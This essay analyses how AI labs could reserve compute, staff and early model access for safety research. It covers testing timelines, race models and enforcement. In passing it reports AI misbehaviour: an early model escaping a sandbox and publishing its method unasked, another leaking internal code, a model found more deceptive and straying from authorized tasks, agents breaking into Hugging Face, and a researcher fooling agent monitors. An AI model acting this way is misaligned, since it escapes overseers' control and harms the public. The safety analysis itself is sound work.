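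Labs that reserve model access for safety work should probably follow this sequence, giving only safety staff access for a short period and then letting a limited number of other employees use the model under monitoring for a longer one. Anthropic's 14-day wait could cover part of the second period, because it bars only capability research.

The lab could also announce the testing period before training starts. In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) proposes that labs disclose which groups will test a model, with what resources, and for how long. Outsiders could then check whether the lab kept to its plan without relying on testers to speak anonymously to a newspaper.

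### What outsiders have been able to find

Outside testers may get access to a model only after much of the lab's staff has it. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), one company said outsiders had finished their safety tests after broad internal use began. Another said outsiders had finished testing for scheming, cyberattacks and awareness of being tested before broad internal use, but had not finished all their other tests by then.

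A promise of testing before release would also not cover a model that a lab keeps for internal use, such as the strongest one in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Zvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

OpenAI has given outside testers access to early checkpoints since GPT-4. They sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI must approve what they publish. Its sample contract treats the outputs of unreleased versions as confidential, so a tester who found a fault in a discarded checkpoint would need permission to describe it. OpenAI offers to pay testers, though some decline, and payment never depends on the results.

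Some outsiders have worked with employee-level access. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research became a contractor at Anthropic to study scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. Most of the project was already complete, but the access let Greenblatt redo some experiments more simply and add others that ordinary access did not permit. Greenblatt asked for as little pay as possible to limit the conflict of interest. Low pay doesn't remove the conflict entirely, because a researcher who hopes for access again has a reason to avoid criticising the lab.

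From mid-February to mid-March 2026, the evaluation group METR ran a pilot assessment of the agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published the results as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning. They could decide which confidential evidence METR disclosed, but METR (2026) says they had no editorial control.

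One METR researcher also spent weeks working inside Anthropic to test how well the company monitors its agents. The researcher played the role of a misbehaving model and could disable or fool the monitors with modest effort. METR (2026) thinks current models would find this very hard, because the monitors could also read their planning. An outsider who could only query the model could not have tested this.

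Reading a lab's internal documents can also reveal a lot. METR (2026) received an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It then examined the company's case that the same model could not automate research, including the staff survey on which that case mainly relied. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies several problems that the published summary did not make clear:

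- The lowest answer staff could choose was a chance below 50 percent that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. A unanimous result would have been consistent with a risk of almost half.
- Five of the 16 respondents first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, and one never directly answered the question.
- The survey told staff that Anthropic would use it to help rule out a dangerous level of capability, which may have influenced their answers.

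METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere, such as its own tests and months of public use. Anthropic could have vetoed publication and chose not to.

The review came too late to affect the release of Opus 4.6. METR began it on March 6 and delivered it on April 27, when the model was already public. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of the much more capable Mythos Preview since February 24, and METR's conclusions did not apply to that model. Anthropic published its own assessment of Mythos Preview's alignment risks on April 7, six weeks after internal use began.

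| Case | Who had access, and to what | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3, 2025 | Staff and outside testers | Days, compared with six months for GPT-4 | Testers reported less thorough work |
| Claude Mythos Preview: review before internal use | Small internal team; first usable version | 24 hours | No coherent misaligned goals found; worst behaviour missed |
| Claude Mythos Preview: internal use | Anthropic staff; several versions | About six weeks before the risk assessment | A few dozen significant incidents |
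| METR's work inside Anthropic | One researcher; internal systems | Weeks | Weaknesses in the monitoring of agents |
| METR's review of automated research risk | Small METR team; internal documents | About seven weeks | Conclusion probably right, evidence inadequate |

### Finding the staff

Anthropic's alignment assessment of Mythos Preview took many hundreds of hours of expert time. OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25 people at the end. If the assessment took 600 hours, a team that size would have to spend three eight-hour days on nothing else.

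Public data on safety staff is sparse and hard to compare. The known numbers of departures from OpenAI and transfers at Anthropic do not show how large their safety teams are now. Elon Musk has said xAI has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety. Zvi objects that a lab needs a safety department even if its capability researchers share the responsibility.

Some capability engineers with no training run to look after could be useful to a safety team within days, because building sandboxes, restricting network access and writing monitoring software are close to ordinary engineering. OpenAI did a great deal of this work in the summer of 2026, when it halted part of its training for two weeks to secure its research systems.

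Judging whether a model is deceptive, or which line of research to pursue, is harder to learn. Experienced safety researchers often disagree about which proposals are better, as Baig and colleagues found, so the field has no settled method to teach a newcomer in a week. Even Anthropic's specialists concluded after their 24-hour review that they should have rehearsed it on an earlier version of the model, and newly transferred staff would have struggled more.

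Safety teams need capability researchers' knowledge of how the lab trained a model and which shortcuts the training may have rewarded. Anthropic reduced Mythos Preview's reckless behaviour by changing the training several times, which would be difficult without the people who run it. A team drawn from both groups is therefore likely to be better than either group alone, as long as its members have worked together before a model reaches the threshold.

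Incentives could still undermine a transfer. A researcher on loan may expect to return to a team whose next launch depends on the safety review, and so may hesitate to recommend a delay. Managers who must give up staff just as capability research becomes most valuable will be tempted to offer the people they can most easily spare. A lab could reduce both problems by naming the staff in advance, making the transfers long or permanent, and including those staff in the safety review of every new model.

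A safety team with early access to a new model can study it and also use it to run tests. Anthropic normally uses an older model to question the one it is testing, but it found Mythos Preview far better at drawing out worrying behaviour, including its own. Anthropic ran the audit with both models and saw no sign that Mythos Preview favoured itself when grading. People still have to check the results, especially if the model could have learned to hide the same faults it is looking for.

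### The risk of giving access early

Expanding early access lets more people use a powerful model before its safeguards are ready. Testing can also cause incidents. A simulated user asked an early version of Mythos Preview to escape from a sandbox and contact the researcher in charge. The model did so, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Another early version made internal code public by mistake. Anthropic admits it did not know how risky these versions were when it first let staff use them, and it had also shared early versions with some outside users. The theft of a helpful-only version could be worse, since the model would not refuse to help the thief.

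Letting a small team of the lab's own safety staff use the model first adds little danger, because the model already exists and other employees will soon be using it. Early access may also prevent a larger incident later. The lab can increase permissions in stages, starting without agent tools or internet access. OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints, restricts who can use them, and monitors every use that involves tools, with staff on call to stop the model.

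A reserve should include compute for monitoring. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20 percent as much compute as the inference being monitored. A safety team that used 5 percent of a lab's compute to run a new model would therefore need about another 1 percent to monitor it.

A lab can tighten security and still give safety research priority. When OpenAI moved its research to more secure systems in August 2026, it prioritized safety and alignment work while a significant number of other jobs remained paused. This was a temporary decision after an emergency, but with a reserve of model access, a lab would commit to this kind of priority in advance.

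The case for giving outsiders early access is less straightforward, because each additional organisation could leak the model. A lab can have outsiders work on its own systems, as METR's researcher did, or show them its methods and results instead of the model. OpenAI took the second approach with gpt-oss, whose weights it planned to publish. The worst-case tests required more computing infrastructure than most outside groups have, so reviewers spent several weeks examining OpenAI's tests and recommending changes, some of which it adopted. This is safer than sharing a dangerous model, but reviewers who see only the lab's own tests may miss risks those tests don't cover.

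## Whether commercial pressure would override a reserve in a fast takeoff

A lab that honours a reserve in an ordinary year might not during a fast takeoff, when the same chips, staff and models would be worth much more to capability research. How soon labs face that pressure depends partly on how much AI already speeds up their work. Current estimates of the speedup range from almost no effect at Google DeepMind to roughly a doubling at Anthropic.

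### How fast AI research is speeding up

OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports a rise from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded on 79 percent of assignments to monitor a training run but only 25 percent of those to write code for serving models. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from researchers handing over different tasks, according to the Russian site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

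The capability of OpenAI's models has risen much less sharply than its agents' success rates. The same article compares two versions of an index of model capability. OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, and Epoch AI's public version by 14 points a year since late 2024. The internal version has risen only 17 percent faster, and the two figures cover different periods. OpenAI's researchers also credited people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, though some who worked on the early stages of training said they had developed ideas together with an agent.

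A large gain on some tasks can produce a small gain overall. If agents did half of all research work instantly and the other half took as long as before, research would go only twice as fast.

Anthropic's data show a similar gap between activity and progress. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that AI had multiplied their output by about four. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's 2026 estimate for research inside the company was a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3.

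In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and its internal capability index had risen steadily. But *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said in an interview published on November 29 that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The lab may have changed within weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using a looser standard. The October report deserves more weight because it rests on measurements.

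Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that data from OpenAI and Google contradict the forecasts of an imminent takeoff. Between June and October, the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete reliably grew far more slowly than those forecasts implied. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures, so the argument is weakest for Anthropic, the lab where METR found a large effect.

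None of this is a takeoff yet. But OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), so a reserve that a lab promised today could be tested within two years.

### Why the pressure would grow during takeoff

In the one-lab model from *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, full-speed capability research is about 28 times as fast at the end of takeoff as at the start. The lab has eight times the compute by then, which speeds up research by a factor of √8, or about 2.8, and its better AI models speed it up another tenfold. By the model's equations, a lab one month behind a full-speed rival therefore trails by about 1 percent of the capability range at the start and about 25 percent at the end.

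Suppose a lab has moved 10 percentage points of its compute from capability research to safety and considers cancelling the reserve halfway through the capability range. Cancelling it would end takeoff about nine days sooner. In an ordinary year, few executives would break a public promise to gain nine days, but in the last nine days of this takeoff the lab covers about a tenth of the capability range. Leaders who believed that the first lab to finish would stay ahead permanently might find those nine days hard to give up.

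How much a lab loses by keeping a reserve also depends on what limits its research. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects compute could become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks shrink. Anthropic similarly argues that progress depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a lab can run at once. If agents can design and code experiments faster than the chips can run them, each reserved chip makes the queue of experiments longer. The lab loses less if good ideas or people to check results are scarcer than chips. Agents still choose research directions poorly, so the shortage of ideas and judgement probably matters more now than it would late in takeoff.

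Leaders would also have little time to deliberate. In Gan's model, a lab could cover the second half of the capability range between two quarterly board meetings. In that case, the executives who allocate chips would decide what happened to the reserve, and the board might learn of their decision afterwards.

### What models of competing labs predict

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which a journal published in 2016, modelled n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's enmity, e, measures how much it minds a rival's success, from 0 for indifference to 1 for regarding it as no better than a disaster. If no team knows anyone's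 capability, including its own, each chooses

s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

With three teams, full enmity (e = 1) and the importance of capability, μ, set to 1, each team chooses a safety level of one third, and the chance of disaster is 67 percent. That chance falls to 50 percent with two teams, or to 33 percent with three teams and half the enmity. Full safety is stable only when μ is at least e times the number of teams. Capability then matters so much that a team gains little by skimping on precautions.

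If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader takes precautions in proportion to its lead, and takes none if it is tied with its nearest rival. Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a significant lead follows similar logic. In the three-team example, the chance of disaster rises to 75 percent. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* qualifies this result, finding that teams may compete less if they discover they are far apart but may cut corners if they discover they are close. It also finds that races where a small lead greatly improves the odds of winning are at least as dangerous as others under most assumptions.

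*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, each devotes a larger share to speed. Beyond a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win (quoted in UChicago Harris, 2026). Below the critical number, extra resources can make the outcome safer because firms spend some of them on safety. In a more crowded race, extra resources have the opposite effect, so labs' growing supply of chips would not by itself make a reserve easier to keep.

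In both models, each lab makes its choice once and cannot respond to what its rivals do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms watch each other and change speed at any time, from 0 for a pause to 1 for a full race. Safety advances at a fixed speed, g. When the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single rate that summarizes how dangerous a race would be if it began with capability level with safety:

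- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and the firms cannot sustain a safe pace together.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances faster, at g = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain, which suggests that a reserve that produces useful safety research could help keep firms from overriding it. The model does not show that firms would fund this research, because they cannot influence how fast safety advances in it.

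In the middle range, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. In one example, a leader that slows down while its rival races earns about 1.5 percent less than it would by racing, but both firms earn more if both slow down. The title of an August 2026 forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, fits this range, because in a prisoner's dilemma each side would do better by racing even if the other slowed down.

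Secrecy makes this cooperation harder. A firm whose internal progress becomes visible only after a delay can build a lead before its rival responds. In part of the range where pacing is possible, firms can sustain it only if that delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour outside evaluators who can see unreleased models. Armstrong and colleagues found that information made things worse, but the teams in their model could not punish a rival for speeding up. Labs in a real takeoff could respond if they learned in time that a rival had sped up.

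Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds rivals to the takeoff model. Three labs each choose how much compute to give capability research, and a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize by 2.5 against each rival. A lab accepts one more month of delay only if it lowers the total hazard, H, by at least

3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 = 0.0825

The first term is the loss from each month of waiting, tripled because each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds. The second is the loss from a lower chance of winning. Under a common rule, no lab falls behind a rival by waiting, so the labs would accept the delay for a reduction of just 0.0025.

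| Case | Capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% of compute | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| One of three labs nearly stops | 35% at its rivals | About 20 months at its rivals | 57% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

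If one of the three labs nearly stops on its own, it achieves 27 percent of the risk reduction that would result if all three did the same. Whether rivals respond depends on the size of the prize. With Gan's standard numbers, a small cut at one lab leaves the others' choices unchanged, but with a smaller prize they would speed up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find, more optimistically, that a credible commitment to caution leads competitors to slow down too.

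In Gan's model, requiring a safety share alone makes the labs race harder. If every lab had to give safety 25 percent of its compute and kept capability research at 50 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 46 percent. But the labs raise capability research to 75 percent, so the chance falls only to 54 percent. The model probably exaggerates this effect, because its labs earn nothing from customers during takeoff and so lose nothing by taking all of the customers' compute. Still, the AI Futures Project's floors avoid the problem by leaving at most 5 percent for capability research.

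Labs also race harder when takeoff is short. If full-speed takeoff lasts 12 months instead of 18 and the contest is equally decisive, all three labs put 95 percent of their compute into capability research. The same total danger is spread over fewer months, so a lab that slows down faces more danger during each extra month and gains less from the delay.

Gan chose how decisive the model's contest is so that racing labs would spend half their compute on capability research. The model therefore can't show that real labs would race this hard. It is more useful for showing that a lab may rationally refuse to delay alone, even if it would gladly accept the same delay as a rule for everyone.

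### What labs have done when safety cost them time

Labs have recently accepted delays. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), safety chief Saachi Jain said OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October 2026, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company's stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

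OpenAI's decision to shelve a finished model is good evidence that a safety test can stop a product, but many such decisions would be harder. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale only since September 3, so OpenAI still had a recent flagship, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Shelving a finished model also takes no compute away from training the next one.

Documented safety and alignment work by OpenAI's staff also grew, rising 77 percent between January and September, the largest absolute increase in any research category, TechRadar reports. OpenAI attributes the increase to hiring and to existing staff changing focus. The company was automating research quickly over the same months, so acceleration has not yet displaced safety staff there. The figures do not show whether safety's share of compute also rose.

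*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary industry slowdown and mandatory safety rules. He did so three days after the company released GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The release does not necessarily contradict his call. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep pace with rivals.

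Anthropic delayed its next training run by at least six weeks and has held back releases for safety, but this did not deter investors. It went public on November 19, offering 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion, and ended the first day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

The listing could either ease or increase the commercial pressure on Anthropic. The money makes it less dependent on next month's sales, but even the whole $81 billion would cover less than ten months of its five largest compute deals, which will eventually cost $103 billion a year. To pay for the rest, the company needs fast-growing revenue, which depends on customers preferring its models to its rivals'. Its shares fell below the offer price within a week (Thomas Terrats, *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, Fortune, 2026),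 but by December 4 they were about 45 percent above it (*OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...*, Fortune, 2026). Anthropic hasn't been public long enough to show how its managers will treat safety work that disappoints shareholders.

These delays lasted weeks, and each lab's leaders chose when to accept them. Both companies were also slowing some of their work at the time, so neither faced a rival moving at full speed. By the equations in Gan's takeoff model, a six-week delay sets a lab back by about 2 percent of the capability range at the start of takeoff and almost a third of it at the end. The labs' recent restraint is therefore encouraging about the early months of a takeoff, but it is little evidence of how they would act in the last months.

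### The commercial case for safety work

Some safety work needs no reserve because a lab would lose money by skipping it. A company that uses an AI agent for unsupervised work wants it to report honestly and stay within its instructions. The faults that the Wall Street Journal reported in GPT-6.1 Astra would have made it a worse product as well as a more dangerous one.

Neglecting safety also exposes labs to lawsuits. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, alleging that it presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). In November, California sued OpenAI over the July incident in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The state alleges that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public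 by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI also lost research time because of the break-in.

Automated research may strengthen this incentive. A lab that relies on thousands of agents is among those most harmed by their faults. It wastes experiments when agents overstate results and has to stop training when they break out of their sandboxes. Monitoring agents takes compute, but a lab that can trust them can let them do more. Leaders who want to win the race would then fund this work without having promised to, and a fixed reserve might tie up chips that the safety teams could use better elsewhere.

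This argument is strong for failures that a lab or its customers notice quickly and can trace to a particular model. It probably applies to most work on reliability, everyday misuse and the security of the lab's own systems. If all important failures were like this, a reserve would add little.

### Safety work that does not pay for itself

The commercial case for safety work is weakest when the problem is a model that behaves well under supervision but would act differently given the chance. Customers would not notice the fault, so fixing it would win no sales. A lab that looked for such behaviour might find a reason to withhold a profitable model, while a rival that did not look could release its own. Early work on this problem also has few reliable measures of progress, so it is harder to defend when another team can promise a quantifiable gain from the same chips.

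Research for later models has a similar problem, because a team studying how to control AI that does not yet exist may produce nothing useful for the next release. Its results may also help every lab, especially if it publishes them, while its own lab pays for all of the work. In Gan's three-lab race, each lab counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds to the labs' businesses, and it does not count harm to anyone else.

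The threat of lawsuits can't fully counter the commercial pressure to override a reserve. A company can lose no more than it is worth, however much damage it causes, and a catastrophe could leave no functioning court to hear the case. A fast takeoff lasting 18 months could also be over before a judge ruled on harm from its first model. Even a lab that expected to lose in court might decide that winning the race first would let it pay the damages.

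A reserve does the most good when it supports research on hidden deception, later models and problems that affect every lab. Commercial pressure would also lead a lab to cut this research first. A lab could protect its product safety budget throughout takeoff, accurately describe it as a large investment in safety, and still stop nearly all of this research.

### Which reserves are most exposed

In a fast takeoff, a reserve taken from capability research would face the most pressure, because it would slow the lab when a short delay loses the most ground to rivals. A reserve taken from compute that serves customers would leave the lab's place in the race unchanged, but it would reduce revenue, and shareholders can see lost revenue in quarterly accounts more easily than they can see slower research. Before takeoff, a listed company might therefore find it easier to take compute from research.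 Once takeoff was under way, it would probably find it easier to take compute from customers, at least for a small reserve. A large reserve would be hard to create without taking from capability research, so it would be much less likely to survive without a rule that also bound the lab's rivals.

Reserves with a late trigger are also vulnerable to commercial pressure. If a lab has to start moving chips and staff in the last three months of Gan's takeoff, its leaders must accept a new sacrifice when they are under the most pressure. If the reserve began earlier, the lab would already have planned around it, and ending it would require a decision that staff would notice. However, starting early doesn't guarantee that a reserve will survive. OpenAI failed to give its Superalignment team the compute it had promised, even though no takeoff was under way and the chips were worth less to capability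 research than they would be during one.

A reserve is also vulnerable to commercial pressure if the lab's own executives decide whether a model has crossed the threshold and which experiments count as safety research. The evidence on both questions is often unclear, so even executives acting in good faith might decide in favour of the lab's commercial interests.

Letting labs judge themselves also weakens restraint at other labs. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms have more reason to race when they can't see each other's internal progress. Labs that can't see whether a rival is keeping its reserve would have a similar reason to drop their own. Anthropic took about two months to publish its safety share for one week in July. With the same lag at the end of takeoff, a lab that dropped its reserve could cover roughly 40 percent of the capability range before its rivals found out.

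## Ways to make a reserve binding

To hold up better than OpenAI's pledge, a reserve needs exact terms and someone outside management with the power to enforce them.

### Exact wording and complete accounts

The easiest way for a lab to make a reserve more binding is to commit to it publicly in precise terms. Executives would still control the chips, but employees, journalists and courts could tell if the lab broke its commitment. In California, a lab that broke a precise commitment in its published framework could also be fined.

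If a reserve is set as a percentage of a lab's compute, the rules for counting the total need as much care as the percentage. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, address the similar problem of how to count the compute behind a model when a law applies only above a certain amount. They would count everything a developer spends on the project, including on abandoned versions, and require an itemised report that auditors can check. Their example of narrow counting is DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million, a figure that left out the stronger model V3 had learned from. A lab with a reserve would have a similar reason to undercount, because a smaller total would mean fewer chips for safety.

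Labs probably already know how much compute they use in total. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) expects them to track it carefully to control costs and plan training runs. The paper identifies sorting compute by use as the main difficulty, which Anthropic's pooled accounts illustrate.

### Telling safety research from capability research

A lab could honestly classify much of its research as either safety or capabilities work, and benchmark scores do not determine which it is. Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, compared safety benchmarks with general capability across dozens of models and found that many of the benchmarks closely track capability and training compute. A lab could therefore train a stronger model in the usual way, score better on these benchmarks and describe the training as safety research.

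Companies do relabel spending when a quota gives them a reason to. China offers large tax cuts to firms that spend more than a set share of their sales on research and development. Large firms cluster at exactly the 3 percent they need, according to a summary on the economics site VoxEU, and the tax cut raised their reported research spending by 31 percent in 2012. But *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, the study behind the summary, estimates that 24.2 percent of reported research spending was really relabelled expenses. If a lab relabelled at the same rate, a 25 percent floor would provide

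0.25 × (1 − 0.242) = 19 percent

of its compute for real safety research. That is still several times what Anthropic provides now, so even a floor that labs game can be worth having. However, safety research is harder to tell from capability research than research is from ordinary business costs, so labs could probably relabel more.

The AI Futures Project's publication rule would discourage labs from doing capability research on their safety compute, because a lab that did so would fund the research alone while all its competitors shared the benefit. Outsiders could also spot blatant violations themselves.

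The deterrent depends on how quickly the lab publishes. A lab that can use a discovery for two months before rivals read about it may still gain more than it loses, especially late in takeoff. Publication also gives capability discoveries to foreign labs and careless ones.

The larger drawback is that labs may keep their best methods out of safety experiments. A team might develop a way of detecting deception on an old model whose code the lab is willing to reveal, and never learn whether it works on the newest one. The AI Futures Project would therefore let labs withhold some code by prior agreement, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Safety researchers could ask outside auditors to approve further redactions, and the auditors would see the full records and make sure that the lab still published any capability progress. This compromise is sensible, but each redaction brings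 back some of the judgement that publication was meant to avoid.

As a fallback, the group suggests keeping the research private and having auditors check that it is for safety. The auditors would also estimate how much the lab's frontier models would gain from any capability insights, and the government would adjust the floor accordingly. Auditors could get some evidence of this gain by training small models with and without a new method, though the results might not carry over to large ones.

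Gan's calculations in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* suggest it would be worth finding out in advance whether safety work also advances capability. Doing so would eliminate the loss of up to 5.9 points that a regulator's ignorance can cause, while finding out whether safety research is unusually unproductive would not reduce that loss.

### What can be checked from the chips

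Cloud providers already record which hardware a customer uses and for how long, along with power consumption and network traffic, though they normally can't see the customer's code or data. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) concludes that providers could probably use these records to distinguish large training runs from inference and to estimate how much compute each used.

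Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, identified training with 98.2 percent accuracy from readings such as a chip's power draw, temperature and memory use. Accuracy was between 43 and 87 percent against the hardest unfamiliar attempts to disguise training. The method also requires readings that the chips' operator can't falsify, which is a problem when a lab runs its own data centres.

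These methods could expose a secret training run during a pause, but they can't verify a safety floor, because training a model not to deceive people looks much like training it to write better code. Agents doing capability research also run inference, just as a model serving customers does. For a customer floor, auditors could at least compare the chip records with customers' bills, but safety research has no bills.

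Confidential computing, which runs a job in a sealed part of the hardware, may eventually help. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could use it to prove specific facts about a job without revealing the model or data. A lab might prove that it had run an agreed safety test on its newest model, which would partly address the worry about experiments on old ones. The technique would be much less useful for open-ended research, because nobody can agree on the code in advance.

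### Auditors, boards and trusts

Judging an experiment's purpose requires people inside the lab, such as the auditors the AI Futures Project proposes. The group thinks whistleblower interviews might be enough if penalties for cheating were harsh. It also points out that an AI auditor could examine confidential material and then have its memory wiped. That would reduce leaks, but a lab's own model would be a poor choice for the job.

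Under the White House accord of September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia promised that outside auditors would assess their safety controls and report to an independent committee of each company's board. The accord creates no legal requirements, but President Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common auditor or testing method. The companies could also ask these auditors to check the share of compute that goes to safety work, but they would first have to promise a share.

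Auditors can report a shortfall, but someone else has to correct it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. It cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, so it would have to work through the board to restore a safety team's compute. That could take too long in a fast takeoff.

According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are the chief executive of Novartis and a former White House official. If the company let this committee veto cuts to the safety share, the committee could act faster than the trust.

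People with formal power can still be forced to back down. OpenAI's directors had no duty to increase profits, yet they reversed their dismissal of Altman within five days under pressure from Microsoft, other investors and staff who held valuable shares (TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*). Vetoing one part of the budget would probably provoke less resistance than firing a chief executive, so a veto might be easier to use.

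### Contracts and donated compute

A lab could have a cloud provider hold the reserved chips in an account that only the safety team can use. Heim and colleagues note that providers already control which accounts can use their hardware, so this would be simple to set up. The lab's executives could no longer take the chips by changing an internal budget. But the provider might agree to release them to keep a very large customer happy. This arrangement would not be convincing for Google, because it would be its own cloud provider.

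A lab could donate the compute to a nonprofit, which would then have a reason to defend it. Once the nonprofit holds a prepaid year of chip time, the lab cannot quietly take it back. The nonprofit also chooses the research, which makes it harder for the lab to pass off other work as safety work. However, the lab could donate its oldest chips or favour friendly recipients. Outsiders without access to unreleased models would also have to study older ones, so donations would suit work such as building benchmarks better than work on the newest models. Donations protect only the compute already handed over, since the lab could still back out of next year's donation.

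### A legal floor

A law can bind a lab's domestic rivals too. The AI Futures Project adds that a compute rule is harder for a government to abuse than a judgement about risk, because the same percentage applies to every company. Officials can't easily use it to punish a company they dislike, and corruption is easier to catch.

The penalty would have to rise with the lab's spending. At Anthropic's second-quarter rate, a 25 percent reserve is worth about $640,000 an hour, so a fixed fine of $1 million would cost the company about as much as an hour and a half of compliance. A fine of several times the value of the missing compute would be harder to treat as a business expense. Even then, the law would not bind foreign rivals.

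### Who decides that a model has crossed the threshold

A lab that runs its own tests can delay a reserve without lying by postponing a test, choosing a harder one or asking for more evidence when the result is close. When Anthropic declared that its threshold for automated research had been met, no compute depended on the decision. If the declaration had required it to reserve a quarter of its chips, Anthropic could have used the same uncertain evidence to justify waiting.

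Independent evaluators have less reason than the lab to delay, but they depend on it for access and their reviews can be slow. One by METR took seven weeks. A fixed date avoids arguments about evidence, but it may come years before the danger or after it.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a hypothetical government project whose teams would submit safety reports at regular intervals, after set increases in compute, and whenever a model showed a listed capability. A reserve could use the same triggers, starting at whichever came first.

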